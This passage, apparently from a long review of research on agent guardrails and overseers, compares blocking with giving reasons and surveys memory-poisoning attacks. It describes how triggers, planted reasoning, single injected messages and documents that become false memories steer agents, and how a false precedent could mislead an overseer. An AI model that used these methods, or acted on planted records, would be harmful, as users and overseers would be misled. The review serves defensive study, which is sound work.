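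Using a different model as the overseer did not improve the gate either. Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety when it checked itself, but only 2.7 with Gemini as the world model and 3.7 with DeepSeek. Even an independent overseer has to predict well.

The gate raised the average token use for a digital task from about 135,000 without predictions to about 850,000, a factor of 6.3. Advice raised it to about 288,000. Every check by the gate sends the history and the rules to the world model again, and every rejected action leads to another proposal and another check.

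Agents reacted to advice far more often than they benefited from it. They asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of the digital runs, depending on the model. After a prediction, the next proposed action changed in 88% to 95% of cases, but the rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. These rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Even so, frequent changes of action after warnings are poor evidence that the warnings work.

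Some of the predictions were wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested seven world models on recorded runs, asking about the current action and, in the digital tasks, up to five later ones. A model could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky actions, because most actions are harmless and correctly passing them raises its accuracy. Several models also missed more risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

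A favourable prediction can also do harm. In one run, an agent asked for a prediction before filing a compliance report because it could not undo the filing. The world model returned a risk of zero, and the agent filed the report as drafted. The benchmark's evaluator still recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. The agent had treated the prediction as confirmation that everything was in order, although it concerned only the filing.

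### Replacing the reason with irrelevant text

To find out whether agents use the content of a reason, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate and corrupted its feedback. One version replaced the explanation with unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Another, called full inversion, turned warnings into approvals and approvals into warnings. They also tried feedback from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which the software runs the action first and observes the result. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

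| Feedback | Risk judgment behind the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no gate | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Original explanation | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox trial | From the trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When irrelevant text replaced the real explanation, safety rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5 points. The risk judgment stayed the same, so Qwen's gain in safety seems to have come from the gate, while the explanation seems to have mainly helped it finish its work. An agent can remove the identifiers if it learns that they are the problem, but if it reads irrelevant text about folders, it has to guess and may give up.

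This comparison does not fully separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the words, because the irrelevant-text version also removed a numerical risk score. In at least some runs the gate compares that score with a threshold, so removing it may have made the gate stricter. Another version garbled only key words and kept both the judgment and the score. For GLM, garbling raised safety and lowered completion, much as the irrelevant text did for Qwen. For Gemini, it lowered both, so a readable reason apparently contributed to safety as well as completion.

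Full inversion reveals even less about the explanations, because it also reverses the gate's decisions. The gate then blocks actions the world model rated safe, including most ordinary work, and allows those it rated risky. Qwen finished very little, so its high safety score probably reflects inactivity. The result cannot show whether Qwen treated the inverted explanations as true.

The better evidence from sandbox feedback helped only Gemini, whose safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen and GLM did about as well as before, or slightly worse. The sandbox shows what one action does, but the agent still has to choose all the later ones.

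A guardrail can give a correct reason for blocking an action but suggest a fix that the agent can't carry out. In one simulated household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the feedback recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that strip to be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

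### Evidence in favour of explanations

Other experiments compare an explanation with a worse alternative, such as ending the task or refusing without comment. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model that analyses each proposed tool call and returns its analysis to the agent. Earlier systems often aborted the whole task when they detected an attack, so a user could lose a legitimate task because a document contained an injection. With feedback instead, agents made 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average and completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks under attack. These figures are for the complete system, so they reflect the guardrail's detection ability as well as its feedback.

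Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, isolated the explanation more cleanly. Their guardrail checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems. They proved that the guardrail admits a call only if the formal policy allows it. The guardrail relies on the database and its own record of events, so the model cannot meet a requirement just by claiming to have met it.

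The test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. The first had no guardrail. In the second, a blocked agent learned only that its tool call had not run. In the third, the agent also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

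| Result over all five models | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later succeeded | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in recoveries was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain in completed tasks was not (p = 0.13). Without a guardrail, agents completed 72.7% of tasks, so giving reasons may have restored about half of the completions lost to the guardrail. No forbidden call ran in either guarded version, so adding reasons did not weaken the guardrail, and almost all of their possible benefit was in helping agents complete tasks.

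Agents solved about three-quarters of the tasks in which they recovered from a refusal, but only about 35% of those in which they met a refusal and did not recover. Giving a reason for the refusal made recovery more common, but the success rate after recovery was about the same with or without one.

Four of the five models completed more tasks when refusals came with reasons than when they did not, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest model completed fewer, 71.2% with reasons against 75.9% without. The reasons can hardly have caused most of that difference, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only with bare refusals, it received no refusals, and so no reasons, in the version that gave them. Chance could account for the difference, since each model attempted each task only once per version and the simulated customer's replies varied.

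Sankar and colleagues also ran ToolSafe on these tasks. It reduced the share of episodes with a forbidden call from 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mou and colleagues had tested it mainly against attacks and harmful requests, but the agents in these tasks mostly broke procedural rules while serving ordinary customers. The large reduction in harmful calls in the earlier tests may not carry over to procedural errors.

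### Messages that disturb a working agent

An explanation after a justified refusal interrupts an agent that has just made a mistake, but advice can also interrupt an agent that is doing well. In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues directly measured the harm from such interruptions in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents, one based on Gemma-4-31B and the other on Qwen3.6-35B. They replayed each run up to a given step, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. Repeating this for every step except the last, with each kind of message, produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

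They compared four kinds of message, none of which could block an action:

- In a reflection, the agent's own model takes stock of its progress and names the next gap to close.
- In critic feedback, a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and sends a corrected next step, or stays silent if it finds no fault.
- In stronger-model assistance, a more capable model writes the next action, and the message tells the agent to carry it out unchanged.
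- In memory-based guidance, an adviser reads the run alongside a list of mistakes from earlier failed tasks. It sends a diagnosis and up to three next steps, followed by the list.

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind of message sent at a random step lowered the average result of runs that already had full marks and so could only get worse. The average loss was as high as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, where a completed task counts as 1, so in the worst case about a third of Qwen's successful runs turned into failures. Some of this loss may come from restarting the run, since an agent can take a different path the second time even without a message.

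Whether a message helps overall depends on how often the agent would have failed without it. Sending one message in every run lowered Qwen's completion rate on AppWorld by 9.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The same policy raised its success rate in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, from 52.5% to 69.0%.

A message improves an agent's overall results only if it rescues more runs than it ruins. This happens when *p* × *r* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails without any message, *r* is the share of those failed runs that the message rescues, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, *r* was about 20% and *d* about 0.5%, so their guardrails would improve the results of any agent that fails more than about 2% of its tasks. A less selective message helps only agents that fail much more often.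 In one test, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, used a failure-rate threshold of 74%. Their agent failed 85.3% of the time, and interventions either helped it or made no difference. They also found that some of the harm from interventions came from interrupting agents that would have succeeded almost immediately.

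Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to decide when a message is worth sending, with a limit on how many successful runs it may disturb. Agents did better with the monitor than without it in all twelve combinations of agent, benchmark and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average. Removing the limit reduced the benefit in nine of the twelve.

The type of message also mattered. With a monitor choosing when to intervene, memory-based guidance raised Gemma's score on AppWorld by 4.5 points, critic feedback by 2.2, the stronger model's action by 1.9 and reflection by 0.8. A diagnosis with concrete next steps thus did better than an action that the agent had to execute as given. The memory-based guidance draws on a list kept from one task to the next, so it carries the same risk as a stored rule.

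Timing may limit how much a guardrail's explanation helps. In runs that a message could still rescue, the first error usually occurred in the last third, but messages helped most around the middle. A guardrail can explain a block only once the agent proposes an unacceptable action, and by then the better time to change the plan may have passed.

### When a reason helps

A reason is most useful when the agent can supply what is missing. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals in their customer-service tests by what it would have taken to put them right:

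| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own set, instead of one of the customer's | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In roughly a fifth of these cases there was nothing the agent could fix, so a reason could at most get it to stop trying. Reasons did help somewhat with this, as agents repeated the same forbidden call 30% of the time after a bare refusal and 22% of the time after a refusal with a reason. The smallest model repeated calls just as often with reasons as without, and recovered from five refusals in both versions, so an agent also needs enough skill to use what it reads. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement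 for Agentic Systems*, likewise add a suggestion to their refusals so that the agent takes a different approach instead of retrying.

When only a call's values were wrong, software could sometimes find the correction. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes to the 252 calls with unsuitable values and found a provably acceptable version of 88, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrected calls sent a refund to the original payment method. The search took place after the experiment, so no agent received the corrections. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction unaided, and it completed the task in 16 of them. In the other 66 cases, it completed the task only 7 times. Stronger agents may account for part of that gap, but it seems worth testing refusals that include a working alternative.

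Telling an agent why its action was blocked cannot make up for a missing permission that nobody can grant. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues set up LeanGuard so that agents could read records but not change anything, and no user or administrator could approve an exception. Agents received full explanations, but their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The charity's agent would be in the same position if it learned that publication needs a manager's approval but had no way to contact a manager.

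### What a high safety score can conceal

In that read-only experiment, the success rate of direct attacks, in which the person giving instructions is the attacker, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In the finance tasks it fell from 35.6% to zero, but the agents' success rate on legitimate work also fell to zero, from 86.7%. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that such figures overstate the protection a usable system would offer. Their telephone-company tasks are better evidence, because the legitimate requests there rarely required any changes. In those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

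The most extreme case is Gemini in the inverted-feedback test by Zhao and colleagues, where it scored a perfect 100 on safety but 4.7 on completion. The safety score with the working guardrail was 72.2, so a reader who compared only safety scores would choose the reversed guardrail.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting a run as a success only when the agent finishes the task safely. By that standard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guardrail produced no overall improvement, although it slightly reduced the number of unsafe completions.

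A safety score can also miss harm that does not pass through a tool. In the read-only experiment, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, although it did not admit a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from what the agents told people, such as a wrong amount for a bill or medical advice that ignored an allergy. A score based only on forbidden tool calls would have counted all 289 as safe.

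## Attacks on agents that retrieve stored examples

Many agents read records of earlier tasks, which can show the model how to handle a similar request. The store soon outgrows the context, so the harness selects a few records that resemble the current task. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found that an attacker who gets a handful of bad records into the store can often control what the agent does on tasks the attacker chooses. They attacked question-answering systems and working agents, not overseers, but an overseer that looks up past cases would probably select them the same way, so some of the results apply to it too.

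### How the harness chooses records

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. When the harness stores a record, an *embedding model* converts the text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training has taught this model to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
2. When a new task arrives, the same model, or a companion trained with it, converts the request into a vector.
3. The harness compares the request's vector *q* with each record's vector *r*. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, (*q* · *r*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖), which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
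4. The harness ranks the records by similarity and copies the top *k* into the context. *k* is often between 3 and 5.

For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a record at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A record at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 with that request, so the agent probably wouldn't retrieve it.

The harness often chooses examples from an agent's memory by comparing only the old requests with the new one. It then retrieves the old solution along with the matching request, whether or not the solution was any good.

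Suppose the housing charity's agent has 1,000 records of finished jobs, and one of them wrongly shows a complaints report going out with contact details left in. The harness retrieves the three records most similar to each new request, so when someone next asks for a complaints report, the bad record may well be among them. It would then be a third of the examples the agent reads, despite being only 0.1% of the store. If the harness picked three records at random, it would include the bad one 0.3% of the time.

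Adding 9,000 records about rent and repairs would reduce the bad record's share of the store to 0.01%, but the agent would still read the bad record because none of the new ones is closer to the request. Three good records of complaints reports could push it out of the context if they matched the request better. Raising *k* to 10 would make the bad record only one of ten examples, but it would also let in records that had previously ranked too low.

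Bad records can also come from the agent's own work. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes retrieval and storage as two operations. Before session *t*, the harness retrieves *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the user's request and *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session. After the session, it writes *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ), where *τ*ₜ is the record of the session, including tool results. A tool result that an attacker alters in session *t* can therefore return as an example from session *t* + 1 onwards.

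### The early attacks

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers questions using retrieved documents. They picked 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The system retrieved five passages for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, it gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. With two larger databases, the attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time.

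Each false text had to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and it had to lead the model to the wrong answer. Texts that met only the first condition succeeded 3% of the time. Texts that gave the wrong answer but weren't specifically written to resemble the question succeeded 69% of the time, since the system retrieved only about half of them.

The attacker needed to know the questions in advance and be able to add texts, for example by editing Wikipedia, but did not need access to the model, the existing passages or the embedding model. However, the attacker could add as many texts as the system retrieved, so almost everything the model read was false. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. It was also lower against an agent that searched repeatedly and reasoned between searches, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets of questions.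 *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that outperformed earlier ones even though the attacker could add only one text per question.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents that act on what they retrieve: a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages, and a health-record agent with 700 past cases. The health-record agent originally had four cases, but they enlarged its store because almost every attack worked on one that small. In the main tests, they added 20 bad records to the driving agent's store, 4 to the question-answering agent's, and 2 to the health-record agent's, or between 0.04% and 0.3% of each store.

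These records were meant to have no effect until a request contained a *trigger*, a short phrase optimised to make the harness retrieve them. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by only 0.74 percentage points on average. With it, the agent retrieved only bad records in 81.2% of tests. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests.

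The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval rate but not the rate of harm. The 62.6% rate of harm may also overstate the attack's effect, because it is higher than 48%, the product of the other two rates. A mixture of good and bad records may sometimes have been enough to cause harm, but some of the bad outcomes may have been ordinary mistakes. Without any attack, the question-answering agent got 33% to 53% of questions wrong, depending on the model and retriever.

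This attacker needed a lot of access. They had to write to the store, inspect an embedding model, and get the trigger into a later request. The embedding model did not always have to be the agent's own, since triggers optimised on one model often worked on others.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct write access to the store. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the answers. The agent saves each query and its reasoning about it as an example for later, in a store that all users share.

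Suppose an attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a plausible reason to look up the second patient instead. The agent follows this reasoning, and the harness saves the result. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the added reason each time. The agent keeps substituting the second patient's data because it retrieves its own earlier answers as examples. Eventually the store contains an innocent-looking question paired with faulty reasoning, which the agent may follow when a doctor asks something similar. A provenance log might show only that the agent wrote the stored example.

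On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant such reasoning succeeded, and the agents later followed it in 76.8% of test queries. The second rate ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 98.9% when it made a shopping agent buy the wrong product. Here too the attacker had an advantage. For the medical and shopping agents, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries, each sent in several versions, with only 50 ordinary ones, so the attacker's records probably made up at least a fifth of the store.

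### Stores that already hold good records

Dong and colleagues tested whether more ordinary records would weaken their attack. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. For swapped medications it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. They suggest that good records about other patients competed with the bad ones because the questions about patients were short and similar in structure.

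Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger effect. They repeated MINJA on a health-record agent with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. With an empty store and *k* = 3, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the store already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates dropped to about 6% and 0%.

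The good records seem to have helped the two models in different ways. They mostly kept the bad records out of GPT-4o-mini's context. Llama still accepted nearly all of the planted reasoning but rarely used it in its final answers, perhaps because the good examples were more persuasive.

Retrieving more records weakened this protection. In tests with four attack queries, success rates rose from 20% and 13% at a *k* of 5 to 38% and 27% at a *k* of 10. The store held ten records, six legitimate and four from the attacker, so the largest *k* could retrieve all of them, leaving none for the ranking to exclude.

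Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. This doesn't quite follow, because Zou and colleagues succeeded among millions of passages, few of which competed for any given question. A patient's protection depends on having plenty of sound records close to the next question about that patient. A hospital may have many such records for a common query but none for an unusual one.

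Their retriever also differed from the usual kind in comparing texts by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A bad record that mentions a second patient's number is further from an ordinary question by this measure, even if its meaning is close. Switching embedding models offered less protection. MINJA worked about equally well with all six embedding models that Dong and colleagues tried. Zou and colleagues found similar results with three retrievers, and with cosine similarity in place of the simpler dot product.

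Rewriting records before storage was a better defence against the early attacks. Some memory systems use a language model to extract the important facts from a conversation and save only those. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three such systems with a store that keeps text unchanged, using a personal, a medical and a financial agent with 2,000 legitimate records each. They also designed a new attack to survive the rewriting. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three agents.

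| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The extraction step often dropped AgentPoison's trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or saved it separately from the harmful content. It also broke up the chains of reasoning that MINJA depends on. The new attack joined trigger and content into one coherent statement, which the extraction step tended to preserve. The attack needed only one bad record, which the system still retrieved more than 95% of the time when legitimate records increased from 1,000 to 7,000.

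The comparison favours the newer attack, because Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation and both older attacks were designed when researchers assumed simpler stores. Their attacker also has to get the trigger into a later request, for example by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise. Even so, the older attacks evidently had low rates more because they didn't suit the store than because rewriting offers general protection.

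### A single interaction

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to one message. The attack targeted a whole topic, such as health or finance, so it did not depend on later users mentioning a particular name or phrase. The message combined a long passage covering the topic, which made retrieval likely, with a short string optimised to control the model's output. The attacker could not read or edit the store but could inspect the agent's language model.

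In MemoryOS, a system that stores conversations in several layers, the bad record reached the context in 46.5% of tests. When it did, it produced the chosen output 76.6% of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. In MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%. Ordinary injected instructions never succeeded in the MemoryOS tests, apparently because they lost their effect among the other retrieved text.

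The record also became harder to retrieve as the store grew. Averaged over the topics, the system retrieved it for 61.4% of the first questions asked on a topic after the attack, but for only 35.4% of the first fifty questions. The attack's success depended heavily on the model. A string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 worked on a fine-tuned copy of that version but failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Optimising it on two sizes together raised the success rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%.

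The target output was a rude refusal to answer, which is easy to detect and does no damage by itself. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the same method could make an agent carry out a complicated action, but they suggest that a single stored message can make an agent useless on a topic.

### How records get written

A different line of work looks at what makes an agent save something in the first place. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assume an outsider who cannot talk to the agent or touch its store, and can only plant text in web pages, emails, files and other material that it reads. They identify four *write channels*, which differ in what starts the writing and what decides the content:

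- In an explicit write, the agent follows an instruction to remember something and saves what the instruction specifies.
- In a policy-driven write, the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- In a compaction-driven write, the harness has the model summarise a long or finished session, and the summary goes into memory.
- In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable set of steps.

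Only an explicit write needs a command; in the other channels, the model decides what to save, so a false fact can be saved even if it contains no instruction. Dash and colleagues trace the weaknesses of these channels to nine causes. For instance, models struggle to track where a passage came from, system prompts are vague about what to save, and nothing checks a record between the decision to write it and its storage.

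The study tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmark has 3,240 cases. After each case, a model judged whether the planted content was in memory. If it was, the agent received a related request in a new session. In the table, "followed" is the share of successfully stored records that affected the agent's later behaviour.

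| Planted content | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, followed | HERMES, stored | HERMES, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
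| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that produces a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

On average, the planted content got into OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of cases and into HERMES's in 66.67%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives a full success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

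HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and starts summarising after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a bad record reaches the model without any search and with the high priority of system prompt instructions. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

Dash and colleagues conclude that eagerly saving and retrieving text helps agents perform well on long tasks but also makes them easier to poison. Their benchmark measured only the poisoning, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The two agents differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the gap to any one of them. In many cases, the software also supplied the planted text directly, so the agent didn't have to fetch it. The trade-off still seems plausible, since an agent that saves more of what it reads will also save more text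 planted by an attacker.

### Screening what goes in and comes out

An overseer could check records before the harness stores them or before the agent reads them, but existing prompt-injection detectors miss many attacks. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences. Retraining detectors on examples of memory poisoning did not help much.

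Tian and colleagues screened records as the agent retrieved them. Three common detectors reduced retrieval of the bad record from 46.5% to between 35% and 39%. A filter for unusual text removed it completely but also rejected 71.8% of harmless records.

Sunil and colleagues tried a system that gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depended partly on the judgement of a guard, which ran on the same model as the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, good and bad, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of those were malicious. Checking the same scores again later could not have caught them. Running the guard on the same model as the agent probably made this worse.

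Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing a claimed change with a reliable outside database. If a record contains the claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's file, the hospital's own system can show whether it has. This check is more independent of the agent than another model's assessment, but it works only for claims that such a database covers.

### An overseer that looks up past cases

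Suppose the charity's overseer stores its past decisions and retrieves the three most similar before it rules on a publication. A false record of a manager approving contact details could then be one of the three precedents, as it was for the agent. If the overseer writes its own records, the reasons it gives may rest on what the agent read, so whoever wrote a tenant's letter could have some influence over the records. Even without an attacker, the overseer could approve one report by mistake, retrieve that decision as a precedent for the next, and save a second bad approval.

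The retests suggest that good precedents offer protection when they closely resemble the case at hand. An overseer will have many such precedents for routine actions and few for rare, dangerous ones. It would therefore have few good precedents to counteract a bad one when a wrong decision could do the most damage. If the agent and the overseer draw on the same store, one bad record could mislead both, so the overseer would be much less independent of the agent.

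The success rates measured in these experiments do not carry over to attacks on overseers, which differ in several ways. The attackers could usually predict or influence the request that started the retrieval. An overseer would probably search with the agent's proposed action, so an attacker would first have to affect that action, and any trigger would have to appear in it. The overseer may also keep its decisions private, whereas MINJA's attacker could read the agent's answers. Many overseers can return only a few verdicts, so a bad record could not make them write arbitrary text. But changing one verdict from "block" to "allow" may be enough, and no one seems to have measured how easily a false precedent does that.

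Unlike stored cases, a short list of rules can fit in the context in full, so an attacker gains nothing by imitating the wording of a request. People can also approve each rule before it takes effect, which would close most of the write channels. But a bad rule on the list affects every decision.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that change through their own experience, distinguishes permission to store something from permission to let it influence a later decision. Following this distinction, the charity's overseer could keep every past case for investigators to read but use as precedents only those that a person has confirmed.

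The distinction also matters for repairs, because deleting a false approval would not remove a rule the overseer had derived from it or a later decision that had relied on it. Chen, Feng and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair such rules and decisions, or on whether the bad influence returns once the agent starts learning again.

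## False memories in assistants that remember across sessions

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can keep notes about their users, including their job, diet or preferred writing style. A false note can affect later conversations much as a bad stored example can, but an attacker can plant one without access to a shared store or any contact with the assistant. A single request from the user to read a document containing the attacker's text can be enough.

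OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A co-lead of that entry writes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the central problem is an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of merely processing it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry also covers poisoned document stores and context windows.

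### How a document can become a fact about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing memories. In the first, the assistant's own model calls a memory tool when something seems worth keeping. In the second, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the exchange afterwards and extracts short factual statements. Both methods store sentences such as "The user prefers short reports".

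When the user starts a new conversation, the harness adds some or all of these sentences to the context. It can include the whole store, choose the few entries most similar to the request, or have another model pick the relevant ones.

The later conversation doesn't include the document, so the model can't see where the memory came from. If a tenant's letter led the housing charity's assistant to save the sentence "The user wants contact details left in published reports", the model would later read it as a statement of what its user wants. The harness may also display the memory prominently. Pulipaka and colleagues put memories in the system prompt for their conversational tests, and the software in *MemoryDojo* puts them directly before the user's request. OpenAI wants its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, but a bare sentence about the user doesn't show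 which it is, and following it looks like ordinary personalisation.

### Getting the false memory written

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 cases the false memory concerned a belief, a preference or a personal attribute, and in 200 it was meant to change how an agent acts, for example where it sends files. The attacker could not see the system prompt, the memory store or any later conversation. Two language models had refined a single reusable text by trial and criticism, and the attacker used it for all the false memories.

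The table gives the share of attempts in which the system saved a memory with the intended meaning.

| Model | Belief or preference, own memory tool | Agent action, own memory tool | Belief or preference, separate manager | Agent action, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
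| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

The separate manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document. The attacker's claim was therefore saved only if it appeared in the answer and the manager then chose to save it. This makes the manager partly independent of the assistant, though how much depends on the model used as the manager. When five managers processed the same conversations, the share of false memories they saved ranged from 24.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases, so they may also save fewer genuine memories.

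Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told the user that it would not follow an instruction in the document to save something. When the other models did not follow the instruction, they mostly didn't mention it. Ignoring the instruction silently protects the memory store equally well, but the user never learns that the document was hostile and may open it again with another assistant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory on the companies' own websites. The attacks succeeded 24 out of 25 times on ChatGPT, 24 out of 25 on Claude and 22 out of 25 on Kimi. These results suggest that the laboratory set-up was realistic, but they don't give a success rate for attacks in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

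### Asking the user to confirm

One possible defence is to save nothing from a document until the user agrees. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version of this with source labels. The harness wrapped the document in tags marking it as untrusted, and the model received a reminder not to save anything from it unless the user directly confirmed.

With the label and the request for confirmation, GPT-5.5 saved 4.6% of false memories about beliefs and preferences, down from 99.8%, and Kimi saved 4.8%, down from 95.0%. Claude and Gemini saved none, but GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek 78.8%. The test does not separate the effect of the label from that of the request.

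The reminder is only advisory. A harness could instead hold every proposed memory until the user approves it, although users might approve everything out of habit.

Another defence, an automatically optimised instruction in the system prompt, reduced the writing rate for beliefs and preferences to between 0% and 6.2% for all six models. When the attackers could adapt their text to the instruction, the rate rose again to 64.6% for Kimi and 25.2% for DeepSeek, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. The models still saved things when users directly asked them to, so the instruction may interfere little with ordinary use. That check doesn't cover useful facts that a model would have saved without being asked.

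### From writing to acting

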